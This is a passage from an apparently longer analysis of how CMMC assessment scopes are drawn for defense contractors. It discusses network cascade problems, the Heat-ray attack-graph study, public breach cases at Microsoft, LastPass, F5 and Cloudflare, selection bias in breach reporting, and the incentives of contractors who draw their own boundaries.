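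The US government faced a related problem in the 1980s, when it wanted to connect computers that officials had approved separately. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) gives each system an accreditation range, the set of classification levels it is trusted to keep apart. For example, one system might be approved for Top Secret and Secret, with every user cleared to at least Secret, and another for Secret and Confidential, with some users cleared only to Confidential.

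Suppose one system is approved for Top Secret and Secret information, another is approved for Secret and Confidential, and the link between them carries only Secret. Each system then handles only the levels it is approved for. But an intruder who broke the protections in the first system could relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it over the link. An intruder in the second system could then relabel the file as Confidential. This is called the cascade problem, because information can leak across three levels through systems that were each approved to separate only two adjacent ones.

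*The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) reports that two people raised the concern at a Defense Department workshop in 1985. One was James Anderson, whose 1972 study supports the case for a small enclave. Millen also gives a way to calculate whether a network has the problem. Let R(a, b) be the risk of a leak from level a to level b. Each system has a resistance, which is the greatest risk it is strong enough to be approved for. The resistance of a path is that of the strongest system an intruder must defeat on it. There is a cascade if data can leak from a to b along a path whose resistance is lower than R(a, b).

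In one of Millen's examples, the risk is 2 from Top Secret to Secret, 1 from Secret to Confidential, and 3 from Top Secret to Confidential. If the two linked systems are each just strong enough for their own ranges, their resistances are 2 and 1. The path's resistance is max(2, 1) = 2, which is less than the risk of 3, so there is a cascade. Replacing either system with one of resistance 3 would remove it.

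This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the weaker system adds nothing to the path's resistance. Millen reports a counterargument by T. M. P. Lee that if the flaws in two systems are independent, breaking both may be about as hard as breaking one system of the next higher grade, or harder. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance against each system, the chance of defeating both is one in a hundred. But if the same flaw in a shared operating system opens both, the chance is still one in ten. Lee accepted that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. It would be especially hard at the radio company, where the same technicians look after the laptops and the servers.

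A simpler test than the full calculation is to compare the accreditation ranges in pairs. If every pair either has no level in common or has one range inside the other, there is no cascade, at least when the levels can be ranked in a single order. Millen and Schwartz proved in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks* (1988) that a condition of this kind is sufficient, and sometimes necessary, to prevent cascading. The two ranges in the example fail the test because they share only Secret and neither contains the other. The test ignores which systems are connected, so it can flag a cascade where none exists.

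Millen also showed that a network can safely count as one system if every part that separates levels is strong enough for the network's whole range. Without that condition, two linked systems can have no cascade and still be unsafe to approve as one. Suppose a system approved for Top Secret and Secret is linked to a stronger one approved for Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. The pair has no cascade. But if the stronger system is then connected to a third, approved for Secret and Confidential, an intruder can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret in the weak system, pass it through the strong one as ordinary Secret information and leak it from the third, all without defeating the strong system.

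CMMC does not use these classification levels, so the calculation does not carry over directly. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* gives a related warning that fits the radio company better. The owner of a weak system may be willing to accept the extra risk, but connecting it to a network exposes other systems' users to it as well. The radio company might reasonably accept ordinary office security for its sales team. But if passwords that open the enclave can be captured on the sales team's laptops, the company has accepted that risk for the Army's data too.

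### When secure parts make an insecure whole

The cascade requires an intruder to defeat two systems, but McCullough, a computer-security researcher, found that a combined system can leak even when every part works as designed. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example.

Suppose a program sends and receives secret messages, then at some point stops and publicly announces whether the total number sent and received was odd or even. Alone, it reveals nothing about the secret messages it received, because it can always send an extra one and change the answer. Two such programs can be connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and a shared signal stops them together. Every message between them counts in both totals, so the two announcements must match if no secret messages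 arrive from outside. If they differ, an outsider knows that at least one secret message came in from outside.

That leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects what the program later does in public. If every part is restrictive, so is the connected whole. Some security properties therefore still hold when systems are connected, but passing a list of 110 requirements does not establish that a system has one of them, so an assessor who approves two systems separately has not shown that they are safe together.

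Ordinary access rights can also combine to give someone access they should not have. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, describe a research organization where Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but Bob cannot read hers. A corporation buys the organization. Charles, a vice president there, gets access to Alice's project papers, and his secretary, Diana, can already read his files. If someone lets Bob into Diana's filing cabinet, he may be able to reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles. Each permission looks reasonable to the person who grants it. Finding the problem requires following the whole chain, as the dependency procedure does.

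### How far control spread in one organization

These examples show that connections between systems can undermine approvals given to each one separately, but not how common the problem is. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon studied the problem at a large, unnamed organization in *Heat-ray* (2009). Their records spanned eight and a half days in March 2007 and covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts.

The researchers turned the records into an attack graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that whoever controls X can control Y. Arrows run from each machine to the accounts that logged in to it, and from each account to the machines on which it has administrator rights. The graph also includes groups of accounts that share permissions, and it has about 4.5 million arrows in all. A login creates an arrow because the machine stores a digital ticket that works much like a session token. An intruder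 can use the ticket on other machines, collect more tickets there and continue. The researchers call this an identity snowball attack.

Researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that at least one person had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have gone on to compromise more than 1,000 other machines, assuming that people keep logging in to the same machines. For a separate sample of 100 machines, the researchers assumed, in the defender's favor, that tickets vanish immediately after login. The median intruder could still compromise over 700 machines within a day.

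The researchers calculated these paths without attacking the organization, and firewalls might have blocked some of them. The data come from a single organization and are almost twenty years old. The study also measured how far an intruder could get from a typical machine, whereas setting a scope by dependencies requires knowing how many machines could reach one particular server. Still, if intruders could spread this far through a company, a secure enclave that relied on its ordinary login system would probably not keep them out.

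### Cutting dependencies

If almost every machine can reach almost every other, a dependency-based scope includes almost the whole company, and the advantages of a small enclave disappear.

The company can respond by using the procedure to decide what to disconnect. It could give the technicians separate accounts for the enclave, block those accounts from ordinary laptops, and require the technicians to use machines reserved for this work. There would then be no reason to include the other 163 laptops. A separate login service for the enclave would take the company-wide one out of scope, and resetting the enclave's passwords in person would do the same for the mail server. The technicians could manage the engineers' and programmers' laptops through a small, separate service.

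If there were three technicians, 40 people would be in scope, including 25 engineers and 12 programmers. At the invented price of $2,000 per person per year used earlier, strict controls would cost $80,000, compared with $50,000 for the engineers alone and $400,000 for everyone. The company would also have to pay for the extra login service, the management service and the dedicated machines. It could leave the programmers out of scope by having an independent reviewer check the tool's source code and compile it inside the enclave, but a good reviewer might cost more than including them.

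Heat-ray is some evidence that cuts like these can work on a large scale. The program proposed changes that would break up the attack graph. The researchers accepted or rejected each one, using guidelines they had developed with the organization's administrators, and the program learned from their answers. After ten rounds they had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. With those changes, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines from 41 of every 1,000 machines in a fresh sample, down from 981. The exercise took less than three hours, although carrying out the changes would have taken longer.

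Many of the changes addressed ordinary problems. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. Automated scripts logged in to many machines with powerful accounts, and administrators used such accounts on machines that didn't require them. For comparison, Dunagan and colleagues tried simpler rules that looked only at the size of each group or the reach of each account. Even with the best combination of those rules, a large attack could still start from about 240 of every 1,000 machines. This result favors examining the connections as a whole over checking each system separately, which is much of the argument for a dependency-based scope.

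One-way transfers can also help, depending on their direction. If the enclave sends its activity logs out through a device that physically cannot carry anything back, the company's monitoring system can read the logs but can no longer change the enclave. The logs may still need protection. A one-way link into the enclave makes it harder to get data out but does not stop a corrupted design tool from getting in, so the build server would remain a dependency. One-way links are also inconvenient because the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived.

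The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (1990) lists other remedies for networks with a cascade problem. An organization can put a stronger system at a key point, keep unchecked software off the machines, or use encryption so that less data is readable on the systems in the middle of a path. It can also remove the connection, but according to the guideline this is practical only when nobody needs the connection for their work.

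Deciding which connections to remove is harder than finding out whether there is a problem. Gong and Qian proved that a computer can check a given set of access links fairly quickly by following them outward. Finding the largest set of links that a company can safely keep is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. The company can still add links one at a time and reject any that creates a forbidden path, which gives a safe arrangement, though not necessarily the most useful one. Later work on cascades, such as Gritzalis and Spinellis's *The Cascade Vulnerability Problem*, looks for corrections with simulated annealing, an approximate search method. None of this should be a serious obstacle for a company with 200 people, where an administrator can probably see which links matter.

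Keeping the scope up to date may be harder. A technician who uses the wrong account on one laptop creates a new dependency in seconds, while a CMMC status lasts three years. The organization in the Heat-ray study already had systems for collecting this information, which had taken years of software engineering work. The resulting map of dependencies also needs protection, since it shows an intruder where to go. For a small company, certifying the controls that prevent new dependencies would be more realistic than certifying a complete list of existing ones. An assessor can try to log in to an ordinary laptop with an enclave administrator's account and see whether the login service blocks the attempt.

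Some dependencies will remain whatever the company does. Administrators have to log in somewhere, which is one reason Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the remaining 41 machines could be reduced to zero. The operating system's maker can also change the code on every server in the enclave by sending an update. The company can check the update's digital signature, but this shows only who released it, not whether it is safe. Testing each update for a month would give more protection against a corrupted one, but would leave known flaws unpatched for longer. An assessor hired by a radio company will not examine the operating system's maker, so even a scope based on dependencies has to leave some out, and the company should record which ones.

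## Intrusions that began outside the protected systems

Official reviews and companies' accounts of intrusions give some evidence on whether separating protected systems from others keeps intruders out, and whether what the intruders want is inside the protected systems.

Many of the best-documented cases come from technology companies, which were protecting email, source code and customers' data, not CUI in a CMMC enclave. Applying the scoping rules to these cases means choosing the data that mattered most in each one and treating it like CUI. The results are judgments, and choosing different data would change some of them.

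### Microsoft's old test account

In late November 2023, a group called Midnight Blizzard began trying common passwords on a small number of Microsoft accounts. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group got into an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that held no production systems. According to Microsoft, the account had no second login step.

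The intruders also used the tenant to reach an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They took over the application, created new applications, and used the old one to give the new ones access to mailboxes. They then read the email of senior leaders and of staff in security, legal and other departments. At first they were looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself.

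Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders had reached a "very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts. It had found no evidence that they had reached source code, production systems or customers' environments.

In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, so its earlier statement about source code no longer held. The email contained passwords and other secrets, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft. The intruders also stole correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, according to *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Microsoft still had no evidence that the intruders had compromised the customer-facing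 systems it hosts, so the separation between those systems and its corporate ones apparently held, although the separation between the test tenant and corporate email had failed.

If the executives' email is the protected data, the application should have been in scope under the CMMC rule, because logical separation has to prevent data transfer and the application could open mailboxes. The rule would probably leave out the test account, which neither handled nor protected mail. A dependency-based scope would add the application on the first pass and the account that could control it on the second.

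Both answers assume that somebody at Microsoft knew what the application could do. Microsoft says its current policies would require a team setting up the same tenant today to turn on the second login step. Apparently the policies had improved and nobody had applied them to the old tenant. A scope drawn from a list of systems in active use could easily have missed that tenant. Listing every application that can read other people's mail and asking who controls each one would be more reliable. Microsoft now gives customers similar advice and tells them to closely check the permissions of accounts no longer in use.

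The later break-ins also show a gap in the dependency procedure. Once someone emails a password for a source code server, anyone who can read that mailbox can also get into the server. A map of permissions would not show this dependency, because it comes from the content of a message.

### The stolen signing key

A different group had stolen email from Microsoft's systems earlier in 2023. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that included private experts, found that Storm-0558, a group linked to China, had read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department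 alone.

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016, so it could sign tokens for any user it chose without needing anyone's password.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing in one place the information for checking both consumer and business signatures, to support applications that serve both kinds of customer. The mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token, so business mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. This failure is well established, and a network diagram would not have shown it.

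How the group got the key is much less clear. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally gave the following account. Microsoft kept its signing system in an isolated production network, where staff could not use email or browse the web. In April 2021 the system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, which should not have contained the key but did. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation.

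If this account is right, Microsoft's own staff moved the key across the boundary during ordinary work. But in March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any snapshot containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key leave the signing environment and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account.

The Board concluded that Microsoft, after investigating 46 hypotheses, still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its own published account was inaccurate, but corrected it only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

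Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a networking company, before Microsoft bought it in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group copied a login token from the device and used it to pose as the engineer. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the stolen key because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. That is a reasonable guess, but the Board found no direct evidence for it.

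The case is therefore weak evidence that isolated networks leak. It is much better evidence about the separation between consumer and business accounts, which failed because one team misunderstood another team's software.

The hypothesis about the snapshot is still useful for testing the scoping rules. The debugging environment could not change the signing system, so a dependency-based scope would have excluded it. A rule based on where sensitive data goes, like CMMC's, does better because it would include a machine that stores a copy of the key. Neither rule would have helped in practice, because the staff who moved the snapshot believed it contained no key.

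The weakness was in Microsoft's systems, which its customers could not inspect. A defense contractor with a well-run enclave and cloud email would have been in the same position. The Board recommended a process for special reviews of FedRAMP-approved cloud services after unusually serious incidents. That seems more practical than asking every contractor's assessor to examine Microsoft.

### LastPass and an engineer's home computer

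LastPass sells a password manager that stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. The company cannot open the vault because only the customer knows the master password. LastPass suffered two linked break-ins in 2022. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes them in detail. In that notice the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £1,228,283.

In August 2022, an intruder took over a LastPass software developer's company laptop. The intruder used a login the developer had already completed, including the second step, to enter the development environment and copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories. LastPass never learned how the intruder got onto the laptop. The intruder had hidden some of the evidence, and a scheduled operating system upgrade had coincided with the break-in.

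At this point the separation between development and production looked sound. The development environment held no customer data, and LastPass kept the two networks physically separate, according to the security company Sophos. The live customer database ran in data centers.

LastPass also kept a backup of the database in Amazon's cloud storage. Copying it required an Amazon access key and the key that encrypted the backup. The stolen source code included an encrypted version of the encryption key, and the key needed to decrypt it was in the work password vaults of four senior employees.

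One of the four, an engineer in the United States, opened the work vault from a home computer. On August 12, an intruder got into that computer through a known flaw in a home media program and recorded the engineer's master password. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work one, a common practice at LastPass, so one password opened both. The intruder used a stolen cookie to get past the second login step.

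While responding to the first break-in, LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18. This did not stop the intruder, who could take the current keys from the engineer's vault. The intruder copied the backup between August 19 and September 22.

Amazon's monitoring sent an alert on October 15 to a mailing list made up mostly of staff from LastPass's sister company. There was confusion about who should deal with it, and the LastPass security team did not hear about it until November 2. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, LastPass said the second break-in lasted from August 12 to October 26. LastPass described a single intruder, but the ICO had no evidence confirming that one person or group was responsible for both break-ins.

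The intruder obtained customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal data, including data on about 1.6 million customers in the UK. The passwords inside the vaults stayed encrypted, and the ICO saw no evidence that the intruder had read any. Encryption may therefore have been the most effective separation in this case, because LastPass did not have the customers' master passwords, so they could not be stolen from it.

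The CMMC rule would probably cover most of the systems involved in this case. Encrypted data keeps its protected status under the rule, so the backup would be in scope. The engineer's vault held keys to the backup, so the vault is security protection data. The home computer that opened the vault would probably be in scope too, for much the same reason that a technician's laptop is in scope when it connects to the radio company's enclave through a VPN. The developer's laptop would probably be out of scope, unless somebody noticed the encrypted key in the source code. A dependency-based scope would include both computers, because the home computer could use the keys and the developer's laptop could change code that LastPass ran in production.

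An assessor would still have had to find out about the home computer, but this should not have been difficult, since LastPass allowed employees to open their work accounts from personal devices. The ICO found that LastPass broke data protection law by allowing this for staff with such sensitive keys and by letting them link their vaults. LastPass has since banned employees from linking accounts, and it finished giving them all company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024.

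LastPass had a cheaper way to close the route through the home media program. Four people held the decryption key, so the company could have given each of them a dedicated computer and blocked their work vaults on every other machine. The case supports looking for dependencies outside the protected system, but it gives little support for certifying the whole company once those dependencies have been removed.

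### Source code and email outside the boundary

The intrusion at F5 shows that separation can protect some systems while intruders take what they want from others. F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and filter traffic to large organizations' applications. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the company learned on August 9, 2025, that a nation-state group had long-term access to some of its systems, including BIG-IP's development environment and a platform where engineers kept technical knowledge. The group took part of BIG-IP's source code, information about unfixed flaws, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

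F5's filing does not give the entry point. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. They said that the group entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet despite the guidelines it gives customers. One of them said that the group then moved into the company's virtual machines and the infrastructure that ran them, and stayed almost silent for more than a year, which can be longer than a company keeps its activity logs. F5 declined to comment, so these details are less certain than those in the filing. They do fit a later admission by Christopher Burger, F5's security chief, who describes the company's controls as "uneven" in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025).

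F5 found no evidence that the group had reached its customer database, its financial and support systems, its cloud services or the development environment for NGINX, another of its products. If F5 had held a certificate that covered only its cloud services, the certificate could have remained accurate even though the group had the source code.

F5's development environment is a dependency for its customers because F5's code runs at the edge of their networks. Two outside firms reviewed F5's finding that nobody had altered the code or the build process. But an intruder can use a list of unfixed flaws without altering either. A customer following the dependency procedure would include F5's build system, which can change the product, but not the knowledge platform, which has no control over the product but describes its weaknesses. A senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises,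 according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported no indication that the breach had affected any customer's network.

In several intrusions at defense contractors, the sensitive data was already on an ordinary network, so the intruders had no internal boundary to cross. In June 2018, the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes that January and February from a contractor working for the US Navy's undersea warfare center. The data included material about a secret project to give submarines a new anti-ship missile. The contractor had kept it on its unclassified network. The newspaper reported that the pieces were not classified individually but could be when combined.

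A February 2022 advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA describes a longer campaign, in which Russian state-sponsored hackers had been targeting cleared defense contractors, companies approved to work with classified information, since at least January 2020. They stayed in some networks for at least six months and repeatedly took email and documents. None of it was classified, but the agencies judged that it gave significant insight into US weapons development and schedules. The hackers concentrated on Microsoft's cloud office service, which many contractors used for everyday work.

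In October 2022, the same three agencies published advisory AA22-277A about an unnamed defense company. Several groups had probably been in its network, some for a long time. At least one had reached the company's email server by mid-January 2021, and intruders still had access a year later. They collected files about contracts from shared drives. The agencies did not know how the intruders had first got in.

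These cases don't show that enclaves fail. If the Navy's contractor had moved the missile data to a small, strictly controlled system, an intruder in the office network would at least have had to cross a boundary to reach it. Contractors holding such data were already supposed to meet NIST SP 800-171 by the end of 2017 at the latest. The more obvious problem was weak security on systems that already held sensitive data, and either scoping rule would have included those systems.

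Email theft is a harder problem for the enclave. An engineer can keep a drawing in a virtual desktop, but people discuss delivery dates, failed tests and staffing in ordinary messages. Much of that may not be CUI, or may be unmarked, but a foreign intelligence service can still learn a lot from a few years of it. A company that puts all its email in the enclave will probably bring most of its staff into scope too, but if it leaves the email out, it should assume that a capable intruder may read it.

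### Cloudflare's separated network

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, provides the best public example of successful separation between systems. In October 2023, intruders stole credentials from Okta, which supplied Cloudflare's login service, and entered some of Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before hearing from Okta, and reported no impact on customers.

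Cloudflare then replaced thousands of stolen credentials but missed four, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. An intruder began trying them on November 14. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, written by senior Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what followed.

The intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug tracker and eventually its source code system. One of the four credentials belonged to an outside application with administrative rights over the bug tracker. The intruder used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and later installed software that gave continuing access to the server. The intruder opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, and viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories. Cloudflare treated 76 of the repositories as stolen, and most of those 76 dealt with backups,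 remote access, identity or the management of the global network.

The intruder used that server to try to reach many other systems, including those that build and release Cloudflare's software, but failed. The intruder also tried to access a server in a Brazilian data center that was not yet in use. One access rule that should have applied there was not being enforced, but the intruder still could not get in. One of the four credentials gave access to a cloud environment that supported Cloudflare's app marketplace, but that environment had no connection to the global network or to customer data.

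On November 23, the intruder added the outside application's account to an administrator group. An automated alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert. The intruder's last known activity was the next morning, ten days after the first probing. CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

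Prince and colleagues believe that a nation state wanted lasting, widespread access to Cloudflare's global network. If so, separation kept the intruder from the main goal but did not protect the documents and code that might have helped in a second attempt. Because of that risk, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in the network. The work occupied much of its technical staff until early January.

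The short duration of the intrusion probably mattered as well. The intruder had continuous access to the server for only about two days, while F5's intruders apparently had about 20 months. It is hard to say how well Cloudflare's boundary would have held for that long.

### Which entry points the scoping rules would cover

The table gives the likely answers, on the generous assumption that each company knew about the systems and permissions involved. For Cloudflare, the protected data is the global network and customers' data. For F5, it is the source code and information about unfixed flaws.

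| Case | Entry point | Link crossed | What the intruders took | Time inside | Entry point in scope under the CMMC rule? | In a dependency-based scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old test account | Test application with access to corporate systems | Executives' email, then some source code | Six or seven weeks before detection | Probably not | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | Business mail accepted a consumer key | Email from 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
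| LastPass, 2022 | Developer's laptop, then engineer's home computer | Keys in the engineer's work vault | Source code and a customer backup | About two and a half months | Laptop probably not, home computer probably | Yes, both |
| F5, 2023–25 | F5's own exposed software, according to unnamed sources | Virtual machines and the infrastructure running them | Source code, details of unfixed flaws, some customer configurations | About 20 months, according to the same sources | Unclear | Probably |
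| Navy contractor, 2018 | Contractor's unclassified network | None needed | 614 gigabytes of undersea-warfare data | Thefts in two successive months | Yes | Yes |
| Cleared contractors, 2020–22 | Office networks and cloud email | None needed | Email and documents | Six months or more in some networks | Yes, where they held CUI | Yes, where they held CUI |
| Defense company in AA22-277A, 2021–22 | Unknown, but the email server was an early foothold | None evident | Contract files from shared drives | About a year | Probably, if the email server held CUI | Probably |
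| Cloudflare, 2023 | Four credentials stolen from a supplier | Into office tools and source code, but not the global network | Internal documents and 76 code repositories | Ten days | Mostly not | Mostly, because the source code system supplies the network's software |

The dependency-based scope covers more of the entry points, most clearly Microsoft's test account, the LastPass developer's laptop and Cloudflare's source code system. It adds little where the data was already on the office network.

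However, much depends on the assumption that the company knew about everything. Microsoft had not applied its current rules to the test tenant. It had also meant to retire the 2016 signing key in March 2021 but put this off, then stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a replacement caused a major outage. Cloudflare thought its four credentials were unused. A company is unlikely to declare something for assessment if it has forgotten it or believes it no longer matters, and an assessor who starts from the company's list will probably miss it.

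A full list of granted permissions would reveal dependencies that login records could miss, such as an application that nobody had used for years. An assessor could ask for every account and application with rights over the protected systems, when somebody last used each one, and who could take control of it. This would probably be more useful than adding hundreds of laptops to the scope.

Firewalls also had little to do with how the intruders crossed into the protected systems. In the Midnight Blizzard and LastPass cases, the intruders used permissions and keys that the companies had issued. Storm-0558 relied on a missing check in the mail system. An assessor could confirm that an enclave's firewall blocks the right traffic without learning about any of these weaknesses. But some of the CMMC rule's requirements cover access rights and login, and an assessor who applied them thoroughly to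 every account with power over the enclave might find some of the same problems.

The record of enclaves looks better if one considers only the most heavily protected systems. Microsoft found no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached its customer-facing systems. F5's cloud services and Cloudflare's global network also seem to have been unaffected when those companies were breached. These are large companies with skilled security teams, so a small contractor should not expect the same results from a firewall and a few settings. Still, separation can evidently stop or delay capable attackers when a company puts enough work into it.

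That success mattered less than it might seem, because the email, source code and technical notes were outside the boundary. On this evidence, a company should worry at least as much about what it leaves outside the boundary as about its strength.

### Cases that never become public

These cases cannot show how often separation fails. A company usually has to report an intrusion that causes serious harm, but it may not have to publish anything if an intruder takes over an office laptop and gets no further. F5 filed under a US rule on material cybersecurity incidents, and LastPass reported a breach of personal data.

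If successful and failed crossings become public at different rates, the success rate among public cases can differ greatly from the true rate. Let p be the share of attempted crossings that succeed, a the share of successful crossings that become public, and b the share of failed crossings that become public. The share of successes among public cases is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of attempts succeed, and that the public hears about 80 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, 8 successes and on average 4.5 failures would become public, so successes would make up 64 percent of the public cases. If half of all attempts succeeded, the figure would be 94 percent. Somebody reading only the public cases would conclude in both situations that separation usually fails, although intruders would get through five times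 as often in the second.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies never discover some successful crossings. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 only because it had paid Microsoft for extra logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed those logs in detail. The Commerce Department could not see most of the earlier activity when it tried to investigate, because it had not bought the extra logging. Nobody knows how many similar intrusions went unnoticed, so the true value of a could be well below 80 percent.

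Many of the accounts also come from the companies that were attacked. Cloudflare had no obvious need to publish as much detail as it did, and it sells the kind of access controls that it credits with stopping the intruder. CrowdStrike's findings make Cloudflare's account more credible, but a company whose controls had failed would have had less reason to publish a similar one.

Early reports that separation held deserve particular caution. In January 2024 Microsoft found no evidence of access to source code, but it reported such access in March. LastPass believed in August 2022 that the stolen backup key was safe because the key needed to decrypt it was stored elsewhere. Cloudflare considered the October break-in contained, but four leftover credentials let an intruder back in a month later. F5's finding that other systems were untouched may well be correct, but when an intruder stays longer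 than logs are kept, less evidence remains to confirm or refute such a finding.

None of the defense cases tests a CMMC enclave directly, because they all happened before CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts. The Defense Department probably has better evidence than the public, because its contracts require companies to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects CUI. It could compare contractors that use enclaves with those that protect a whole network, and publish the totals without naming anyone. It would have to allow for differences in the companies' size, how attractive they are as targets and how likely they are to notice an intruder.

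Planned tests would avoid much of the selection problem. A company could give authorized testers an ordinary employee's laptop and account, let them try to reach the enclave for two weeks, and record the result whether or not they succeed. If testers reached the enclave at 20 of 50 contractors, the department would know that 30 attempts had failed and that attacks of that kind succeeded 40 percent of the time. The rate could be higher for a foreign intelligence service, which has more time and skill than most testers.

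## Who draws the boundary, and what a reader of the certificate can learn

Few customers can send testers into a supplier's network. Most rely on the certificate and the records behind it, so it matters who chose which systems to assess and whether a customer can find out what they chose.

### The company goes first

Under the CMMC rule, the company proposes the scope, and an outside assessor can challenge it. If the assessor finds an Army specification on an accountant's laptop, the laptop is a CUI asset even if the company declared otherwise. Government assessors can also check a contractor later, and their findings override an earlier status.

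But the company chooses and pays its outside assessor, so an assessor known for disputing boundaries might lose business. The program bars assessors from certifying systems they helped to prepare, which removes a worse conflict of interest but not this one. In a self-assessment, nobody outside the company needs to see the boundary before the company reports its score. Most contractors are assessing themselves while Phase II is suspended.

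A tight boundary saves money and can also raise the score. The scoring method starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of −203. A requirement generally counts as unmet if any in-scope system that has to meet it fails to. Suppose the radio company's enclave meets every requirement, but its office network has failures worth 80 points. The company scores 110 if it declares only the enclave, but 30 if it declares both, which is below the 88 needed even for a conditional status.

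Leaving out the office network is legitimate if the Army's specifications never reach it. If engineers keep copies of them on the office file server, the score of 110 is false. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which is the case.

### Systems left off the page

Under the Department of Defense's Level 2 scoping guide, a contractor must be ready to justify leaving a system out but does not have to document it. The asset inventory and network diagram that the contractor gives the assessor cover only what is in scope, so the assessor may hear the reason for an exclusion in a meeting and never see it in writing. The assessor also does not keep a copy of the system security plan. Two years later, it could be hard to establish why the contractor excluded a particular server.

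The security plan fills part of this gap because it must describe the system's connections to other systems. The radio company's plan should therefore mention the firewall's link to the office network. It might not mention the build server if staff carry the design tool across on a USB drive.

It would help if the company listed the outside systems that connect to the enclave, supply its software or hold accounts with power over it, and gave a reason for excluding each one. For a company of 200 people, the list would probably fit on a page. It would omit systems that everyone had forgotten, though the company might discover some of them while writing it.

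### What a CMMC record shows, and to whom

Contractors report their results in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database. Each entry gives the level, the date, the score, whether the company still has gaps to close, and the codes the government uses to identify the company's sites. For scope, it gives a brief label such as "enterprise" or "enclave" instead of a list of machines.

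A bidder must give the contracting officer the identifier of every system that will handle the government's information under the contract. The officer then checks that each one has a current status at the required level. But the officer does not normally receive the network diagram or the security plan, and has no easy way to notice a system that the bidder failed to list.

Other readers learn less. The database is not public, and a prime contractor cannot look up a subcontractor's entry and has to ask the subcontractor instead. A private assessor's certificate has to name the company, the assessor, the level, the date, the identifier and the site codes, but it does not have to describe the system.

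Some of this secrecy protects security, since a full diagram would help an intruder. But that doesn't justify leaving out a one-sentence description, such as "Virtual desktops for 25 engineers, excluding company email and software development". A customer could learn a good deal from that description, and it would be of very little use to an intruder.

### Settlements over undeclared systems and doubtful scores

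If a company misdescribes its systems, the main legal remedy is the False Claims Act. It lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

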